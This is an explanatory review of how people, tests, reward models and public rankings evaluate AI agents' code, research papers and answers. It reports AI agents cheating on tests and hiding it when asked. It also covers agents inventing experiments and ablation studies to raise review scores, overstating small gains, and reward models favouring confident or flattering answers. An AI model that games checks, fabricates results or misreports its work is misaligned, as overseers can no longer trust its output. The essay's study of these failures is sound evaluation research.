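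| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences near the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the choice of model clearly has a large effect on how often an agent cheats. It may have less effect on how often honest work is wrong, which Gray Swan did not measure here. An agent could write the bill-splitting function without cheating.

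Cheating also depends on what reviewers accept. In experiments with six frontier models, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% did the same. The rate was still 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. A project that merges whatever passes its tests may therefore encourage cheating, because each accepted cheat becomes an example for the next agent that reads the project's history.

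Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute instead used an AI monitor to read each model's full reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

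Logs are useful because agents have not managed to falsify them so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its task and deceived someone. In 5 of the incidents METR collected, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

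### Where running the code stops helping

Code is still a favourable case for reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among their "crisp" tasks, which have clear success criteria and on which experts reliably agree. Anyone who doubts the bill-splitting function can run it on 1,000 cents and three people, whereas two people can argue about an essay indefinitely. Once written, the test takes almost no effort to repeat after every later change, while a human reviewer would have to read the code again.

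A test is only as good as its author's understanding of the task. If an agent wrongly assumes that bills always divide evenly, it will probably write both the function and the tests on that assumption. Even hundreds more tests from the same agent may then add very little. Having someone else write tests from the specification, without looking at the code, would help more.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict for coding benchmarks, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. Task descriptions don't always match the tests either, since the people involved often settled the details in long discussions. This seems to have been a minor problem in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

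Maintainability is harder to test because it concerns changes that nobody has made yet. A function that duplicates an existing one can work for a year, until somebody corrects one copy without knowing about the other. Maintainers can often predict such problems because they know the rest of the program. METR was probably paying them largely for that knowledge.

Sometimes people draw the wrong conclusion from code that works. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents that passed benchmark tasks by looking up information about the solution that they were not supposed to have. The submitted fix may work when a reviewer runs it, but that doesn't show the agent could have worked it out itself. The reviewer has to read the log to see whether the agent looked up the solution.

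Research code has the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes an experiment to test whether another model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The name is good by the usual standards of readable code, but if the model under test can read it, the model may behave well because the name shows what the test is for. The program would run without errors, and the results would look reassuring. Renaming the file takes a few seconds, but a reviewer first has to think about what the model can read.

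## Research papers and reports

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, the best-known attempt to automate the whole research process, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers. Language models propose ideas, search for similar published work, write and run the code, plot the results and write the paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the bar for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

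This was a real blind test, but a fairly easy one. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted, and one of The AI Scientist's three was. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for it.

People also chose which ideas to pursue and which papers to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the system generated about 40 ideas. The team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best paper from each set. Nobody edited the text or the code, and the team is open about the selection. Its aim was to see whether the system could produce even one paper that passed review. But the acceptance is evidence about the best papers experts could find among the system's output, and is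 only weak evidence about a typical one.

### What the workshop reviewers missed

The accepted paper tested whether a change to the training method would help a small neural network handle arithmetic expressions it had not seen. It reported that the change did not help, which fit the workshop's focus on disappointing results.

Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. Suppose a network correctly answers every question it saw in training, and those questions make up 57% of the test. If a new method raises the network's accuracy on the remaining questions by 10 percentage points, the overall score rises by only 4.3 points. An overlap like this can hide a real improvement, which is a serious problem for a paper reporting that a method doesn't work.

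Some faults were visible without the code. One caption misinterpreted a graph. Another graph showed one type of network clearly outperforming a second, contrary to the text. The description of the method was also misleading. A reader could easily think the change applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the numbers that represent each input symbol. The reviewer who gave the paper its highest score, a 7, made this mistake in the summary and reported being fairly confident in the assessment.

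The reviewers made sensible requests, such as a better justification of the method and tests on other kinds of network. But neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlapping data or the graph that contradicted the text. The reviewers could hardly have found the overlap without the code, but they could have found the contradiction. The team had already checked the code to some extent, because it chose its submissions partly by whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound by workshop standards, which seems generous given the overlap.

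### How much of a verdict is luck

A single acceptance would be weak evidence even without these problems. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process (summarised in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

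Lu and colleagues report that in the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other accepted and 17% of those it rejected. So if the first committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers, the second will accept about 12 of those 25 and about 13 of the other 75. Two committees choosing at random would agree on only about 6 acceptances, so the process is better than a lottery. But authors can resubmit. If a rejected paper has a 17% chance at each new attempt, it has a 43% chance of being accepted within three more tries. A very bad paper would presumably have a lower chance each time.

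The 17% comes only from comparing one committee with another, so it is not quite a false positive rate. Neither committee knew which papers were sound. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues say performs on a par with people. They base this partly on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. Both the human committee and the automated reviewer, tested on papers from 2025, scored 66%. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committee. Its score was still equal because it rejected fewer of the accepted papers. The human committee is therefore the better choice if the main concern is bad papers getting through.

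### Papers checked against their code

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) report much less flattering results from an independent test of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the original version with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and gave it a topic (making recommendation software use less energy), a working program and two starting ideas. The system added ten ideas and rated all 12 as novel, although several were well-known techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

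One experiment that did run concerned cross-validation. In the ordinary version, a researcher splits the data into several parts and trains a model once for each part, holding that part back for testing. The new version was supposed to save energy by adjusting the number of parts. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time. The system also failed to rerun the ordinary version for comparison. The results made the new version look more accurate, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because it is designed only to save energy. A reader who didn't know what the method was designed to do would take this for a good result.

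Many of these papers were not polished either. Four had problems such as missing figures or unfinished sections, including the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper had five references. Beel and colleagues compare the papers to a student's work rushed to meet a deadline, and think an instructor who didn't look closely at the code might still pass them. Each paper required about $6 in model fees and three and a half hours of human work.

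The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, but it missed the most serious flaws and instead cited problems such as the use of a single dataset. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections were not very informative.

Better models have made the crashes rarer, but some of the less obvious faults remain. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Claude Code, a coding agent. The system starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. It generated 18 papers, and the researchers picked three of the best and compared them with the code and the experimental results.

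None of the three papers cited a non-existent work or had test data leak into its method, which is clear progress. But the papers described experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. They also drew conclusions that their graphs didn't support, and one described a step that was only an unused option in the code. The invented experiments were in the secondary analyses, not the main results, and Miyai and colleagues think human reviewers might easily miss them there.

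A subtler fault kept appearing during development, in a task that involved telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The test program processed images in batches, each containing either only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones, as is normal in that field. The system often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its whole batch, so the score drew on other images with the same correct answer. This improved the test results, but the advantage would probably disappear in ordinary use, where both kinds of image arrive mixed. The system could have reported the improvement truthfully, with working code and real numbers. According to Miyai and colleagues, human experts can spot this mistake immediately, but a reviewer from another field may not know how the test program arranges its batches.

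The system's search also resembled the best-of-20 example. It could make up to 50 attempts to improve a method, and it stopped as soon as a working version beat the original. If scores vary at random from run to run, each useless change has roughly an even chance of beating the original. Miyai and colleagues accept that the system may have found some of its improvements by chance.

### Asking for more evidence can produce invented evidence

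In Miyai and colleagues' project, an AI reviewer sometimes criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The writing agent often responded by making up ablation studies, and the paper's review score went up.

The reviewer could not have noticed, because it saw only the paper. The researchers told the agent not to invent data, but found that also giving it a clear summary of the experiments it had run was more effective. Neither measure completely solved the problem.

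High scores did not reliably indicate honest work. For one of the three starting papers, the researchers chose a generated paper that an AI reviewer had scored 6 over two scored 6.25 and 6.50, because they had read the higher-scoring papers and found more false numbers and claims in them. This is only a handful of papers, but if a reviewer rewards extra experiments without being able to check that they happened, inventing them is the easiest way to raise the score.

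### Review by people who had studied the same question

The workshop reviewers had limited time and no special knowledge of the exact question. Kirgis and colleagues tried nearly the opposite arrangement, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. An AI agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

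The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would use the model's internal workings to detect harmful changes in the data and ignore harmless ones.

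Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, further credits for running experiments, and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews from several AI tools. It had five days, which the researchers extended to six. They also stepped in to fix a software bug and to ask for a more readable rewrite, because the first versions were inscrutable.

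| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". The reviewers gave specific reasons. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide a useful alarm. The reviewer Viet Nguyen agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every other signal would fail.

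The same paper proposed another alarm that didn't depend on the model's internals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen also couldn't tell which method had produced the results, because the main text described one statistical test and an appendix described a completely different one. The mismatch is a good example of a deep error, since a reader could accept either description on its own.

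The personality paper's measurement was circular. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words even if nothing else about its behaviour has changed. David Africa, the reviewer, also objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits and gave little justification for its small training datasets.

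### Why the agents' papers failed

The agents were good at the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with little help. Of the researchers' colleagues who answered a survey beforehand, nine out of 11 had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor judgement about what counts as a publishable answer. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak, so they tended to end up with their least interesting ones. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

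The agents put their papers through about 15 rounds of self-review and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they mixed the serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims, although they needed to design a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

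Neither agent started again with a new approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Both agents also lost track of their instructions and exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected their papers without a review.

Dishonesty does not seem to have been the problem. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result, although 7 of the 11 colleagues had expected selective reporting. Their subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating its limitations thoroughly, but a paper can do that and still draw a conclusion that its experiments don't support.

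The papers also weren't fluent, at least to an expert. They scored 1/4 and 2/4 for clarity even after the rewrite. Africa called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen couldn't quickly tell what was important. So badly reasoned AI research isn't always well written, and the prose in some of it gives a specialist plenty of warning. A non-specialist might mistake the same dense prose and many caveats for rigour, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this.

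Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than blind reviewers. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. The core researchers are openly sceptical that AI will soon rapidly improve itself, and acknowledge that this could have affected their choices.

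Still, bias can't easily explain a contradiction between the main text and the appendix. The researchers also repeated the TabPFN task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. The new model found a dataset with real changes, an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again failed to run large enough experiments or produce a new contribution.

The AI reviews are harder to interpret. They consistently rejected the agents' two drafts, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Including some sound papers would have shown whether the AI reviewers can recognise bad research.

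### Good ideas on paper

Nguyen and Africa both thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas. The agents then had trouble turning those hypotheses into results. This could mean agents are bad at carrying out good ideas, or that the ideas were never as good as they looked.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how research ideas from a language model compare with human ideas once researchers carry them out. In their earlier work, expert reviewers had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the new study, they randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either a person or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

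Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, including for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. People carried out both sets of ideas, so weak AI coding can't explain the difference. The reviewers seem to have overrated the AI proposals when they had only the descriptions to judge.

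Newer models may have better ideas, and 43 projects are not enough to be confident about the final ranking. But the result suggests caution about using reviewers' ratings of proposals to measure how good AI is at research. Proposals can easily leave out difficulties, partly because the author may not have met them yet.

### Write-ups that overstate small gains

A result is easier to judge when there is a known human result to compare it with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used this approach. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes.

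The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The 2% figure may not reflect what Anthropic's models could do, since Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

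The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". For example, if the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, 15% of that gain would be 1.5 points. An agent could correctly report the 1.5 points and call its method a promising advance, and a reader who didn't know that the human method gained 10 would have little reason to object. Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had chosen a problem with a known answer, which a company asking an agent for a new discovery won't have.

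In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results. Repeated critical review may have pushed them towards caveats. Weak research can be written in either a cautious or a confident tone, so tone is a poor way to sort AI papers.

The problem seems to persist in the latest models, though the evidence on them is less specific. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

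### Complex writing as a sign of quality

All these tests used papers that AI systems wrote almost entirely by themselves, but far more papers come from people who use AI to help with the writing. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues examined such papers in three large collections of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They estimated from the text which papers had AI help, and treated later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a sign of quality.

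More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without AI help, but a worse chance among papers with it. Researchers also posted more papers after they started using AI, so reviewers' workload was growing just as writing complexity stopped being a useful shortcut for judging papers.

Complex writing may not cause the rejections. Researchers with weaker results or less experience might rely more on AI, for example, and the method for detecting AI help is bound to make some mistakes. But the reversal suggests that sophisticated language alone doesn't win reviewers over, since they rejected many of the papers that had it.

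The study can't show how many unsound papers reviewers let through, because it uses their decisions to measure quality. If a journal published a paper whose test data overlapped with its training data, the analysis would count it as good.

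## How the bias enters preference data and reward models

AI companies collect raters' verdicts in bulk, train a reward model on them and use its scores to train other models. If many raters share a habit, such as favouring longer answers, it can influence everything the trained models write.

The standard formula for turning a difference in scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Splitting each answer's score into two parts shows where polish comes in:

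P(A beats B) = σ(a × (soundness of A − soundness of B) + b × (polish of A − polish of B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1. The weights a and b measure how strongly raters respond to soundness and to polish.

Suppose a, the weight on soundness, is 1 and b, the weight on polish, is 1.5. If answer A is one unit sounder than B but one unit less polished, the log-odds that a rater prefers A are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so raters choose A in only 38% of comparisons. If the two were equally polished, they would choose A in 73%. These raters respond to soundness, and they would look competent in any test where the sounder answer was also the more polished one.

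The reward model's training data contain the two texts and the rater's pick, but not a or b. If the sound answers are usually polished too, a model that rewards only polish will predict the picks almost as well as one that rewards soundness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that more data doesn't solve this, because many reward functions can fit the same comparisons.

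The formula is only an approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million votes from a public ranking of AI models and finds that votes between two versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. When two answers are nearly alike, people seem to decide on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the ranking, so the formula is good enough for what follows.

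### What selection adds

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. RLHF also favors high-scoring outputs, but it does so by changing the model that generates them.

Let the reward be soundness plus half of polish. This weights polish much less than the previous example did, and if a is still 1, the sounder but less polished answer would now win 62% of comparisons. Suppose soundness and polish are independent and normally distributed across outputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Polish plausibly varies more, since a model can easily add headings or drop a caveat.

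The variance of the reward is 1² + (0.5 × 3)² = 3.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.80. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it raises the reward by about 3.2 on average. Soundness accounts for 1 of the 3.25 units of variance, so it contributes the same share of the gain, or about 1.0. The other 2.2 comes from polish. Each unit of polish adds only 0.5 to the reward, so polish rises by about 4.4.

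Choosing by soundness alone would have raised soundness by 1.77, so the preference for polish loses nearly half of the possible improvement. Polish also rises 4.5 times as much as soundness however many outputs the company generates. Someone who watched only the reward would see a gain of 3.2 and might mistake all of it for better work.

Soundness still rises in this example. With these numbers, it would fall if the correlation between polish and soundness were below −0.67. That could happen on tasks where honest work needs many caveats, which make it less pleasant to read.

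### More ratings do not remove a shared bias

Companies often ask several people to rate the same pair and take the majority view. This reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct a bias the raters share. In the 38% example, a majority of 5 raters would pick the sounder answer about 28% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters less than 1% of the time. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of what these raters prefer, which in this example is the less sound answer.

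Some apparent noise may also be bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled view to report. When asked which of two unfamiliar answers is better, they may form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, or just pick one to finish the task. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people give almost random answers when asked the same political question again a few months later.

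Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction rather than just adding noise. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% alone doesn't prove this conclusion. The raters were also judging harm, on which people's values differ, rather than whether an argument holds.

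They recommend showing raters some items twice, rewording others and swapping the order of the answers. These checks seem sensible and easy to run, but a rater can be consistent without being accurate. A rater who always chose the longer answer would pass all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will similarly look reliable, even if the company meant something else.

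### What reward models score highly

Researchers noticed the link between confidence and ratings before they looked for it in reward models. In the 2023 data from Hosking and colleagues, overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text sounded and at 0.53 with how complex it was. Better texts may sound more assertive, so these correlations don't show that tone raised the scores.

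Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each gained one feature: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature they used 100 questions, and three people compared each pair of answers, one with the feature and one without. Scores from four reward models favored a different answer from the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

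Lists were an exception. Reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked it too, so the scores mostly matched human taste, though this doesn't show whether people are right to want so many lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did in the rewritten pairs. Training may have amplified the slight preference in the data, but the rewriting also made the jargon more obvious than usual, which may have put people off.

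Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. So a reward model can be more biased than the people it is supposed to imitate.

Later reward models have different problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, mostly near the top of the public ranking. On school maths problems, they measured how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, both when the correct solution was about 170 words long and when it was padded to about 480. Padding should make no difference. An older model did much better when the correct solution was padded, but several newer ones did worse. The developers of those newer models had selected training data to discourage long answers, and the models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above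 a long correct one.

The bias towards confidence was more consistent. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the one without the hedge a higher score. The same bias could lower the score of the honest version of the best-of-20 report, because it hedges its conclusion that the method "probably" does nothing.

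Reward models can also favour answers that go along with a user's mistake over answers that correct it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the scores of 64 answers of each kind. For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

AI models that judge answers directly are not obviously better than trained reward models. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

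### Style control in public rankings

Public rankings of AI models face the same problem, and their operators have tried to measure b. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one rating per AI model.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains the style control that the site introduced in 2024. The method adds four terms to the rating formula, for differences between two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as almost equal (a token is a word or part of one), while 40 against 20 counts as a large gap. A regression then estimates the ratings and the style weights together. If models tend to win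 more often when their answers are unusually long, the regression attributes those extra wins to length rather than to the models.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. At that weight, between two equally rated models whose answers differ only in length, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

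Arena later tested emoji and tone as well. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell after the adjustment. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Companies therefore have a reason to exploit voters' tastes, and adjusting for those tastes reduces the benefit.

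Similar preferences appear on other sites. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won only 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder.

Style control's main weakness is that nobody has measured the answers' soundness, so the regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. If voters prefer long answers because they are more complete, adjusting for length removes credit for real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would help.

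The style features also tend to occur together, so their separate weights are unreliable. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they looked at bold alone, 19% after adjusting for other formatting, and 11% after also adjusting for length and language.

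In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same four terms to two rounds of votes on their own site. The table compares the resulting weights with those Arena published in 2024.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

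The two rounds used the same interface, but the weight on bold text fell from 0.223 to roughly zero while the weight on length more than doubled. Both samples were small, with wide margins of error. The rounds also involved different models and questions, so there may be no single value of b. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped adjusting for style by default in its ranking of search models in August 2025, because style had different effects there.

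On the live French ranking, turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusted rankings agree better with tests of ability than raw ones. For 38 models with scores on a broad capability index, the correlation with those scores was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything they measured. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

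Even a perfect estimate of b would not take away the votes that a model won with a subtle mistake nobody noticed.

### Retraining models on votes

Huang and colleagues also tracked how the votes were used in a round of training. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant. People compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and each agent then had three days to improve its own model using the votes. An NVIDIA-trained version of the base model served as a fixed reference in both rounds.

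In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when it was only slightly longer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Nobody told the agents about this pattern. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had ranked last with style control, and its median answer was 61 tokens. After retraining, its median answer was 508 tokens, and its gap to the NVIDIA model had shrunk from 207 points to 35, even with style control.

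Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap. But the median gain on tests of ability was only 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's version, and the models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on the tests.

The agents may have learned to do more than pad their answers. About a fifth of the DeepSeek-trained model's original answers were under 150 characters, which is too short for many questions, so its later, longer answers were probably more useful. Another model's median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model kept its ranking. Votes can reflect what people find useful but be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

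The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about AI judges that agree with people. WildBench, a test in which an AI model scores chat answers, ranked the ten first-round models in almost the same order as the voters did, with a correlation of 0.95. Two competition maths tests had correlations with the voters' ranking of 0.10 and −0.30. An AI judge could match human voters this closely partly because both favour long answers.

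### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with extra training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and kept the same winner. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest improvements for vagueness and jargon. The models did about as well as before on a general test.

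However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been favouring these features more than people did. In the new pairs, the response with the feature always loses, which teaches the model to penalise the feature even when there is no excess preference to correct. Pairs with the same content in two styles, labelled as ties, might work better because they would push b towards zero but not below it.

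A simpler correction is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a public reward model. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had none of these effects.

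The best-of-16 example shows how this can happen. If polish consists of two independent and equally variable parts, length and confidence, then removing length from the reward makes selection raise soundness by about 1.2 instead of 1.0. But selection also raises confidence by 2.7 instead of 2.2, because length no longer affects which response is selected. The real result was worse, probably in part because a model can shorten its responses by dropping hedges.

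The usual way to check a corrected reward model is to test it on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because training with the reward model changes which answers the language model writes, and the new answers may be unlike any in the test. Testers therefore have to examine outputs produced after training or selection, and measure how confident and flattering they are as well as how long. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to show that the correction had succeeded.

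Fein and colleagues correct a reward model by finding the direction in its internal activity that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removing it. This reduced the biases about length and hedging without much loss of accuracy, but they classify flattery as too complicated for such a simple fix. Lamparth and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later used five corrected reward models to choose among outputs. The correction still helped with four of them, but results got worse with the fifth.

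### Narrower questions, expert raters and checkable results

These corrections are all meant to reduce b. A company can also try to increase a, so that raters respond more strongly to soundness. If a rose from 1 to 3 in the opening example while b stayed at 1.5, the sounder but less polished answer would win 82% of comparisons instead of 38%.

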